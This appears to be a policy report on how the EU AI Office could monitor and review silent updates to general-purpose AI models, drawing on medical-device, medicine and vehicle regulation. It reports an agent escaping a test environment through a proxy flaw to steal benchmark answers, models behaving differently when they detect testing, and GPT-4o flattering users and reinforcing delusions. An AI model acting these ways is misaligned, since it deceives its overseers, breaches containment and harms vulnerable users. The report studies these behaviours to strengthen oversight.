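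There are signs of unreported changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes one found by accident. Each day the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 when its knowledge ended. It usually said January 2026, but on six days in September it said August. On those days its comments were also about 16 per cent longer and its scores for hypothetical reforms were lower. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but these simultaneous differences suggest that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

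In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent models 248,400 requests over 13 months, asking whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Only one of the four models tested in September 2025 was still available under the same name when Facchini repeated the test a year later, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

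Providers can change a model without changing its name, and they sometimes say so openly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept one name through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one in the safety report. Six also had terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. These terms could discourage the academics whose tests the Office would partly rely on, and Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest.

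Most tests use the API, the interface through which other software queries a model, but the public mostly uses apps. An Office that monitored only the API could miss a change in an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models about conspiracies and delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. They also found that GPT-5's behaviour under one API name had reversed within two months. Testing the app took more work because research assistants had to copy the messages across by hand.

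### What an alarm cannot show

An alarm shows that answers have changed, but not why. Miao and colleagues found that for some models, even changing the settings slightly set off their test, though the model was the same. New hardware can have a similar effect.

A test that detects no change is also weak evidence that a model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass should not be taken as proof that the reseller is supplying the right model, because the test covers only the prompts used. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by the text they produced, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the original model. The Office would therefore do better to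 keep its prompts secret, replace them regularly and send them from ordinary-looking accounts.

To find out whether a change is dangerous, a monitor needs prompts that test for danger. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. The shift was confined to a few kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would not have shown it. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model to learn how much difference to expect from noise alone.

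One of the two models could reason before answering. Its answers looked normal with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, but its behaviour worsened steadily with reasoning off as the harmful share grew. Larger commercial models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test with reasoning both on and off.

Outside tests cannot cover a model that the public cannot yet use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation, so monitoring public services would have given no warning of it.

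### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how an unannounced change can pass a company's checks and still go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had wanted a more intuitive personality and had focused too much on short-term feedback.

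The automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and did not announce it because the company expected the change to be subtle.

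Users soon noticed the change. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about the story by 30 April. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after starting the rollout, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

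| Date in 2025 | What happened | What a regulator could have seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Testers had doubts, but OpenAI decided to launch | Nothing, unless an employee had reported it |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolled out the update | Different answers in ChatGPT, with no explanation |
| 26–27 April | OpenAI reviewed feedback, then changed the system instructions late on Sunday | Complaints from users, then another shift in the answers |
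| 28–29 April | OpenAI restored the earlier version over about 24 hours | Answers like those from before the update |
| 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed account | The likely causes, the testers' doubts and the missing test |

A daily check of the ChatGPT app would probably have flagged a change by 25 April. But unless some of the prompts invited flattery, for example by presenting a reckless plan and asking for an opinion, the Office would not have learned that the model had become more flattering. A check of dated versions through the API might have found nothing, since OpenAI described the change as an update to ChatGPT.

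The case predates the Act's duties for model providers. Under the present Code, a provider that expected only a subtle change would probably have judged it immaterial and sent no report before release. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behaviour problems block a launch. Its quick reversal of the update is only partly reassuring, because ordinary users can see flattery. If an update had made the model better at helping someone design a pathogen, few people would have noticed, and those who did might not have complained.

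### Reports from people

Employees can know about a change before anyone outside the company. In July 2026 the news agency AP reported that the Commission had launched a Whistleblower Tool for technology workers and a Compliance Tool for users, both for reporting illegal conduct in confidence. The emphasis on illegal conduct may limit what the Office hears. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update were concerned about quality and safety, and it was far from obvious that launching the model would break any law. The Office would learn more if it also explicitly invited reports of unannounced changes and overruled warnings.

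Companies that build products on a model have a commercial reason to watch it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they run a fixed set of tests on each update and hold back any that fail. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests that developers share the cost of monitoring through community-run observatories, which could also give the Office data it didn't have to collect itself. The Act gives these companies a right to complain to the Office about a provider's infringements, but their complaints will be lopsided. A company will complain at once if its product breaks because a model refuses more requests, but it may not report a model that refuses fewer, since its product may work better as a result.

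A Commission official said the Office would also follow concerns from national regulators and citizens (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If several national authorities receive similar complaints about unrelated products built on the same model, the model is a likely cause, and the Office is best placed to connect the cases. The Scientific Panel can also raise an alert.

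### Choosing which changes to examine

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) asked early on how the Office would allocate its scarce resources. In the recent research, Abraham and Bucknall come closest to an answer with a proposal for what providers should do after a change. They would require a full re-evaluation after a marked gain in capability, a marked change in refusals or a new dangerous ability. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a new tool, filter or system instruction would require a log entry. Their thresholds are illustrative, but the Office could sort its own alarms and tips in the same order. It could then use four criteria and a random sample to help decide which to examine first.

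The Office should give most weight to **a likely gain in dangerous capability**. As Caputo argues, much recent progress comes from letting models reason for longer. Training compute does not measure this progress, so the Office should look instead for the kinds of change that the Code lists as possible grounds for updating a Model Report, especially further training in fields such as programming or biology.

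**Weakened safeguards** can make existing capabilities more dangerous. The simplest measure is how often a model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. A lower rate may be an improvement if the older model refused harmless requests too, so someone has to read a sample of the answers.

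**Reach** matters most for harms that build up across many people. When a model has 500 million weekly users, even a slight increase in flattery affects a great many conversations. Reach matters much less for biological weapons, where one capable user may be enough, so the Office should not overlook a model just because few people use it.

**The provider's record** of reporting changes indicates how reliable its reports are. *Silent Revision* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what changed. Only redlines, which mark every alteration in the text, identified more than half of the material changes. The Office receives each new version of a signatory's Framework and could make the same comparison. It should penalise concealment rather than the number of changes reported, or the most open providers would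 attract the most reviews.

**A random sample** checks whether the other criteria work. Without one, the Office would examine only what it already considered suspicious and would not learn what it was missing. If one in ten of the changes ranked as harmless is in fact serious, examining 20 of that group at random gives the Office an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one serious case (1 − 0.9^20). Because the Office has to justify each request for a provider's records, it could draw the sample from its own alarms. Random selection would also make it harder for providers to predict which changes would escape review.

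A needless review takes up scarce staff time, distracts the provider's engineers and, if it happens often, makes companies less willing to cooperate. But failing to review a dangerous change can leave the model in use until the next six-monthly report, or until somebody is hurt. Suppose a review takes ten staff days and reliably catches the problem, while missing a dangerous change does damage equivalent to 1,000 staff days. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic for severe risks, so most reviews in a well-run programme would find nothing wrong. The Office could not review every change above such a low threshold, so it would have to rank them and start at the top.

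### Which risks should come first

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She named cyber risks as a possible starting point. The case for this is that cyber harm is severe and has already occurred, in the break-ins of 2026, and that a small team can build expertise in only a few subjects.

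Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission against putting all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. In remarks reported by Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, she argued that supervision should cover the full range of risks and not follow the headlines. The Commission's list of systemic risks also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The GPT-4o update supports her argument, since a team that tested only for hacking skill would have found nothing wrong with it.

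The two positions are closer than they appear. Touzet also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they have not yet produced a visible incident, and her main point was about which providers to watch. The amount of work involved also suggests a compromise. Adding prompts on manipulation or discrimination to a daily check takes very little work, so monitoring can cover every risk on the Commission's list. Thorough examination takes much more, and should focus mostly on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, where a single missed change could do the most irreversible harm. The Office should keep some time in reserve for other risks in case monitoring or complaints point to a serious problem.

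## How regulators of medical devices, medicines and vehicles handle product changes

Providers largely determine which changes reach the AI Office, because they judge which ones are material. Regulators of physical products cannot examine every change to a scanner, a vaccine or a car either, so they too rely on companies to separate important changes from trivial ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree on future changes with it in advance. The EU sorts changes to medicines into tiers. Under a United Nations regulation, authorities audit the process by which carmakers update software. The US vehicle safety agency does not approve changes beforehand but can force a recall.

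| Rules | Who classifies a change | What the company files | Time for review | If the classification is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | The maker, against a plan the FDA has approved | Nothing for a change that follows the plan | The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and aims to decide most cases in 90 working-clock days | The FDA can seek seizure of the product or a court order |
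| EU medicine variations | The company, using a published list | A report, a notification or an application, depending on the tier | 30 days for minor changes, usually 60 for major ones | The authority rejects the change and the company must stop using it |
| UN Regulation 156 | The carmaker, through an audited process | An application, if the update affects an approved system | No fixed period | The authority can withdraw the carmaker's certificate |
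| US vehicle recalls | The carmaker | A defect report within five working days of finding a safety defect | None before release | The agency can investigate, order a recall and seek penalties |

### Change plans for AI medical devices

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022, Congress added a provision, now *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, that lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application.

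The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether the software will make it automatically.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
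- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA wants the plan to contain a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a maker can plan to retrain a skin-cancer detector on data from more patients but not to turn it into a detector of heart disease. If the plan lists a change and the maker has followed the protocol, the maker records the change and releases it. If the new version misses a pass mark and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and keeps the old version. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and a maker in doubt can ask the FDA's reviewers. For well-defined changes to a maker's own product, the FDA also offers a shorter application, the Special 510(k), which it aims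 to decide within 30 days.

According to the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, a maker that departs from its plan would generally make its device "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a device is illegal.

The same guidance addresses small changes that add up to a large one, a problem that the Code of Practice leaves open. The maker should test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version, so that a gradual decline that looks harmless from one version to the next shows up against the original. Many US devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, known as the predicate. As a second protection, the statute bars a version changed under a plan from serving as a predicate until the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Under the Code, by contrast, the provider's own full assessment is enough for a model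 to serve as a reference model.

Fibresolve, an AI system that reads chest scans, shows how a change plan works in practice. It helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised version 1, which uses only the scan, together with a change plan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 when those figures are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Under a margin the protocol had fixed beforehand, the test had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in either the share of patients with the disease that the system detects or the share of patients without it that the system correctly clears.

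Version 2 caught 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and version 1 caught 34. That difference is too small to prove an improvement, but the result ruled out a 10-point decline. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 cases. Some of the researchers work for the maker, IMVARIA. A company that reuses one set of patients for every new version could also slowly tune its software to that set. Still, readers of the study can see what changed, what the pass mark was and whether the new version met it, which outsiders can seldom do for an update to a language model.

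Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 plans among the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent. The two counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because the public records are inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans. The same study counted 170 devices of all kinds with a plan by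 April 2026.

The public summaries that the radiology study examined did not mention continuous monitoring or the point at which worsening performance would trigger retraining. Prior review also misses some problems. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 had recalls, and that about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

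### Tiers for changes to medicines

An EU authorisation for a medicine covers its ingredients, factories, packaging and leaflet as well as its medical uses. Companies keep changing these while they sell the medicine. EU law calls the changes "variations" and sorts them by the harm they could do.

| Tier | Typical change | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Type IA | The company stops using one of several factories | It makes the change and reports it within 12 months, or at once for some changes |
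| Type IB | It lengthens the medicine's shelf life | It notifies the authority and waits 30 days |
| Type II | It adds a disease that the medicine treats | It applies and waits for approval |
| Extension | It adds a new strength or form | It applies much as it would for a new medicine |

The Slovak medicines agency, ŠÚKL, calls the type IA procedure "Do and Tell". For type IB, EUPATI's *Post-Approval*, a course for patients, uses the phrase "Tell, Wait and Do". The authority can object to a type IB change within 30 days but doesn't have to formally approve it. *Type II variation and worksharing assessment timetables*, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published before the recent reform, includes rounds of 30 and 60 days. The clock stops while the company answers questions, so the calendar time can be much longer.

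A published list assigns common changes to tiers and states the conditions for each. A change that is not on the list is type IB by default, but the authority can move it up to type II if it could have a significant effect. A company can ask the authority for advice on the right tier, which the authority must give within 45 days, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by Eurlexa (2021). If the authority rejects a type IA change that a company has already made, the company must stop applying it immediately.

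The AI Act leaves such doubts to the model provider, with no default tier, waiting period or 45-day answer.

The EU has reformed its variations system, partly because the number of variations has grown, according to the EMA's *New variations guidelines*. A revised regulation has applied since 1 January 2025, and new guidelines setting out the detailed tiers have applied since 15 January 2026, according to the EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*. Companies now collect most type IA changes into a single annual update. The HMA, the network of national medicines agencies, gives transitional rules in its own *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*, under which the first such change after 15 January 2026 starts the yearly cycle. A few changes still need separate reports.

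Even the lightest tier of changes creates work for regulators. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Tables on assessment times for national variations* (2025) show 1,663 type IA cases for human medicines in 2023, of which the agency finished 54 per cent within its 30-day target. Cases took an average of 270 days in the third quarter of that year but 20 days in the first quarter of 2024, when the agency met its target in 98 per cent of cases. The tables don't explain the change, though clearing old cases could have produced the 270-day average. An authority that asks for reports of minor changes needs staff to process them.

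### An audited update process for cars

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in vehicles. The EU has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Before an authority approves a type of vehicle, it examines how the manufacturer identifies the vehicles an update is meant for, how it checks that the update works with their other software, and how it determines whether the update affects anything the authority has approved. If the process is sound, the authority gives the manufacturer a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still meets the requirements.

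The manufacturer then classifies each update itself. It doesn't need to contact the authority about an update to the music player. If an update changes the steering in a way that affects its approval, the manufacturer must apply to extend that approval or obtain a new one before sending out the software. It must keep records of both kinds of decision, so that an auditor can later ask why it classified a particular update as irrelevant to the approval.

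The regulation also introduced a software identification number, or RXSWIN, for software that matters to an approval. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so steering software, which falls under Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, along with data for checking that nobody has altered them. The number changes when an update requires a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the register.

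### Recalls by software update

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. They can sell a car or update its software without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, tell the owners and repair the fault free of charge, even when the repair is a remote software update.

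A carmaker has to decide whether each update improves the car, which needs no report, or repairs a safety defect, which requires a recall. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the lights of emergency vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was already investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. In October it told Tesla in a letter that a manufacturer must file a recall when an update mitigates a safety defect, and asked why Tesla had not done so.

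In December 2023, 28 months after NHTSA began its investigation, Tesla recalled just over two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with more warnings. Tesla carried out the recall but did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. In April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because cars with the new software were still crashing. It soon listed 20 such crashes. Drivers could also reverse part of the remedy.

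NHTSA has had few specialists for automated driving. The press reported in February 2025 that its office for automation safety had about seven people, three of whom lost their jobs in that month's federal cuts. The agency reportedly lost more than a quarter of its staff later that year, mainly through voluntary departures. The office's size may have changed since, and it was never NHTSA's whole capacity, because defect investigators work in a separate office. The AI safety unit has over 40 people, more than that office had, but it supervises products that can change every week.

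### Why approval and intended use matter

The rules for medical devices, for medicines, and for vehicles under UN Regulation 156 all start from a product that an authority has approved. The authority can compare later versions with the approved one, and can withdraw its approval if the company misclassifies a change. The AI Act requires no approval for general-purpose models. In this respect it is closest to the US rules on vehicle recalls, under which the regulator mostly acts after the product is in use.

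The Office can partly make up for the lack of an agreed version by comparing later versions with the Model Report. The lack of an intended use is harder to make up for. Fibresolve does one task, and a test on 300 patients can show whether a new version still does it. A language model can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and its provider may not know about many of its uses. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an FDA plan is not "blanket permission" for new uses or for replacing the model without restriction. A new version of a general-purpose model often brings new uses, and sometimes all its weights are new.

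The AI Act includes something like a change plan, but only for high-risk AI systems, which have an intended purpose, such as helping a bank to judge loan applicants. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not require a new conformity assessment if the provider described the change in advance, during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) finds a further gap in both the Act and the FDA's rules. A plan covers versions that don't exist yet, so the useful figure would be how often a training procedure produces a bad version, but neither set of rules explicitly requires it.

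Several papers propose extending advance planning to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes the FDA's plans as the key to allowing medical agents that update themselves. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) offers a concrete design for credit decisions, in which the language model stays frozen and only its harness, the instructions and settings around it, can change. Edits must come from a fixed set and pass a fixed admission rule, so the provider can document every possible version before release. In the paper's tests, the system accepted at most four changes in a run with the full rule, compared with up to 13 without it.

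The design works because little can change in a harness of at most 253 characters. By contrast, nobody could list in advance the versions that might result from retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### A change plan for a language model

A provider that wants to retrain its model to answer medical questions better, and to agree the change with a regulator in advance, could write a plan with the FDA's three parts. In the description, the provider would state that only answers to medical questions will change. In the protocol, it would commit to running the old and new models on the same requests, counting the non-medical answers that differ, and releasing the new model only if their number stays below a limit. In the impact assessment, it would explain what could go wrong, such as more confident advice on dangerous doses, and which tests would catch it.

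Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tried out the central part of such a plan. In their method, the developer declares before training which requests an update may affect. It publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text, so it can't redraw the boundary afterwards. The researchers call the share of decisions that change outside the boundary leakage. If m is the share of requests inside the boundary, the overall share of changed decisions is

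m × (rate of change inside) + (1 − m) × leakage.

This separates the change the developer wanted from the change it promised to avoid. Limiting only leakage, rather than the overall rate, avoids penalising useful updates. The method also doesn't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, because it only compares the two models' decisions.

The researchers trained 256 variants of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. Ordinary updates changed many decisions outside their declared area. With a common low-cost fine-tuning method, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell inside it. After one medical update, 9.9 per cent of the non-medical decisions had changed, and 7.7 per cent had switched between right and wrong. Accuracy outside medicine nevertheless rose by 1.1 points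 because the new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancelled out, so a provider that reported only accuracy would have seen no problem.

The researchers then trained the models to keep the old model's decisions on a set of ordinary prompts while learning the new material. This cut leakage by a factor of three to seven for most of the low-cost updates, and many updates could then meet a 5 per cent limit. Checking took a few hundred to a few thousand requests. On one of two models, the method reduced an already small medical gain. A change plan therefore looks feasible for products that choose among fixed options, such as a system that sorts insurance claims.

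It failed for open conversation, where no update met a 5 per cent limit on leakage. A server handles requests in batches, and small rounding differences between batches can alter what a model writes. When the researchers only regrouped the requests to an unchanged model, the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of its chat responses changed, which is well above the limit. A regulator could raise the limit, but one above 21 per cent would let through almost any update.

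Even where the test works, the 5 per cent limit is generous. One of the updates, which taught a model a new policy, applied to 8.9 per cent of requests and changed 23.7 per cent of the decisions on them. That is about 211 intended changes in 10,000 requests. The limit would allow about 456 changes among the other 9,110 requests, more than twice as many.

The figure also doesn't show which answers changed. If one request in 100,000 is for help with a biological weapon, a model could start answering all of them and add only 0.001 per cent to its leakage. A sample of a few thousand ordinary requests would probably include none of them. For systemic risks, the plan would need separate tests made up of dangerous requests, with a much stricter limit.

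The largest obstacle is that an honest declaration may cover every request. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, for example, was meant to improve the model's personality in every conversation. Declaring this honestly would have left no requests outside the boundary, and so no leakage to measure. Usama and Qadir make the general point that a boundary around everything gives zero leakage and no information. Many of the updates that matter most to the AI Office are similarly broad, because providers want their models to become generally more capable.

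A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore have to limit what the model may become able to do, whatever the purpose of the update. It could set a maximum score on a test of hacking skill and a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests. Such limits suit compression, new system instructions and small rounds of fine-tuning, where the provider has some idea of the result in advance. They are much less suitable for a large retraining or a powerful new tool, which should still get a full assessment because the provider may learn the effects only afterwards.

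Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives a reason to doubt even these limits. Rost calls the FDA's plans the standout innovation of its system, but argues that oversight works there because reviewers can still understand the devices. Some advanced models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so they could stay below a maximum score without being any safer. Rost compared only six arrangements, was the only person to rate them, and acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as capable models do. The objection is strongest against plans that rely on a single test score. It also applies to the evaluations that providers already run under the Code, so it is a stronger argument for better tests than against fixing limits in advance.

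*Confidently Wrong* (2026) addresses how to certify a product when the model inside it may change without notice. It proposes keeping the language model out of the running product. The model helps to write a set of legal rules, experts test them, and a fixed program then applies them. Any later change to the model can affect only the next set of rules, which the experts test before use. Companies that build products on a model can protect themselves this way, but the method doesn't help the AI Office with chatbots and agents whose value lies in using the model directly.

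### What the AI Office could adopt

The FDA's double comparison is the simplest practice to borrow. The Office could ask providers to compare each changed model with both the previous version and the version in the current Model Report, and to specify numerically how large a change would undermine the report's case. This would mostly make an existing duty more precise, and it would catch a large gain that accumulates in small monthly steps.

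The Office could adapt the annual update for medicines to cover model changes that providers consider immaterial. Each provider could send the Office a short quarterly list of these changes, with a sentence of reasoning for each. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers, so the Office would get 20 to 60 lists a year. Asking for a full notification each time could create a backlog like Denmark's. A list would be enough for the Office to see which decisions it could question and to draw a random sample of entries. The Code doesn't require such a list, so the Office would have to agree it with signatories or ask for the information case by case.

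The default tier for medicines would be harder to copy. Requiring providers to notify the Office of any unlisted change and wait 30 days would cover doubtful cases, but neither the Act nor the Code lets the Office impose a general waiting period. The wait would also delay repairs to safeguards, which should be released quickly. An agreed list of typical changes, showing which ones the Office thinks usually need a new assessment, would bring some of the benefit without new law.

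A software identification number would help with changes that a model's name does not reflect. Some providers already offer "pinned" names for versions that are supposed to stay the same. Facchini found that only Anthropic, of six providers, promised this without restrictions, and that even its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. None of the providers' contracts guaranteed a stable model. A number modelled on the RXSWIN would have to change whenever the weights, filters, system instructions, tools or reasoning limits did. The provider would keep a register of the configuration each number referred to and show it to the Office on request. An online service has no diagnostic port, however, so the Office could not confirm from outside that the number matched what was running. The Office's own monitoring could at least flag cases where a model's answers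 changed but its number did not.

Auditing how providers manage updates, as UN rules do for carmakers, would suit a small staff because one audit covers many changes. An auditor could pick ten updates that a provider had called immaterial and check the records of each decision. But a certificate shows only that a company has a sound procedure. Carmakers apply their procedures to parts such as steering and brakes, for which other UN regulations set requirements, while no comparable standard exists for how much a language model may help a hacker.

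The Office could adopt NHTSA's principle that unannounced repairs must be reported. A provider that discovers a dangerous ability in its model and removes it with a new filter may have no serious incident to report. The Office would learn from the repair that the original assessment had missed something, which other providers might have missed too. The Autopilot recall is also a reason to test such repairs independently, since 20 crashes happened in cars that already had the remedy.

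## Testing a changed model

Once the AI Office has chosen a change to examine, a technical team must find out whether the changed model is more dangerous than the version the provider last assessed. One example is the fictional company's May 2027 update, which retrained a model on programming and let it run code on a remote computer. The team would get access to the old and new versions, run the same tests on both, probe by hand wherever the results differed, judge whether the risk is still acceptable, and write up the work so that others can repeat it.

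| Step | Skills | Facilities and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain access | Lawyers to draft the request, engineers to specify the connection | A secure connection; servers with AI chips if the team needs the weights |
| Rerun fixed tests | Software engineers and a statistician | An isolated network for agents; computing bought from the provider or a cloud company |
| Probe by hand | Specialists in hacking, biology or manipulation | Vetted staff and a secure room for dangerous answers; little computing |
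| Judge the risk | The same specialists, with risk analysts | Access to the confidential Model Report; almost no computing |
| Write it up | The testers and a lawyer | Secure storage for the full records of each run |

### What Article 92 allows

The Office needs no special power to query a publicly available model. For deeper access, Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether a provider is meeting its duties when the information it has already requested is insufficient, and it can investigate the systemic risks of a model classified as having them. The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows a systemic-risk evaluation "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, so the Office doesn't have to wait for one, though Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* presents an alert as the occasion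 for the evaluation. The Office must consult the AI Board of member states before it evaluates a model. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect, sets out the details. The Commission can request access through an API, internal access, source code, weights, the servers that host the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It sets the deadline and can set a minimum speed, since a slow connection could make a large test impossible. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the testers' activity, since the provider could otherwise collect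 the test questions and train the next version on them.

The regulation doesn't explicitly mention a version of the model without safeguards, but it forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks the test questions seems to be such a constraint.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. Its August requests for information covered independent external evaluations, and Mondaq describes an evaluation by the Office as the next step if the answers are inadequate. In December 2026 a spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

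How far the power extends before a model's release is also unsettled. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) argues that the Act applies from pre-training onwards if the provider plans to sell the model in the EU. A provider could respond by invoking the research exemption, which some lawyers have cited in connection with the 2026 break-ins.

### Choosing the level of access

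Testing through the public interface shows the team what users get, filters included. It is cheap and can be done without telling the provider, but the team can't tell a change in the model from a change in its filters.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what the model itself can do, which matters because users sometimes get around safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical staff according to Mint, tests models for hacking skill this way. The test environment then has to contain the model, which the environments in the 2026 break-ins failed to do. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, OpenAI's agent used an unknown flaw in the proxy server that supplied software packages to the test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to find the benchmark answers. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation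 runs and traced its own three cases to a configuration error. A regulator would have trouble enforcing the rules against others after causing such an incident, so it needs isolated networks and engineers whose main job is to check them.

Internal records, such as training logs and earlier test results, can let the team learn in a day what it might take weeks to infer from outside. The fictional company's records would show which programming examples it had added and what its lighter evaluations had found. The team needs people who have trained large models themselves to read such records, because they can notice when a test is missing.

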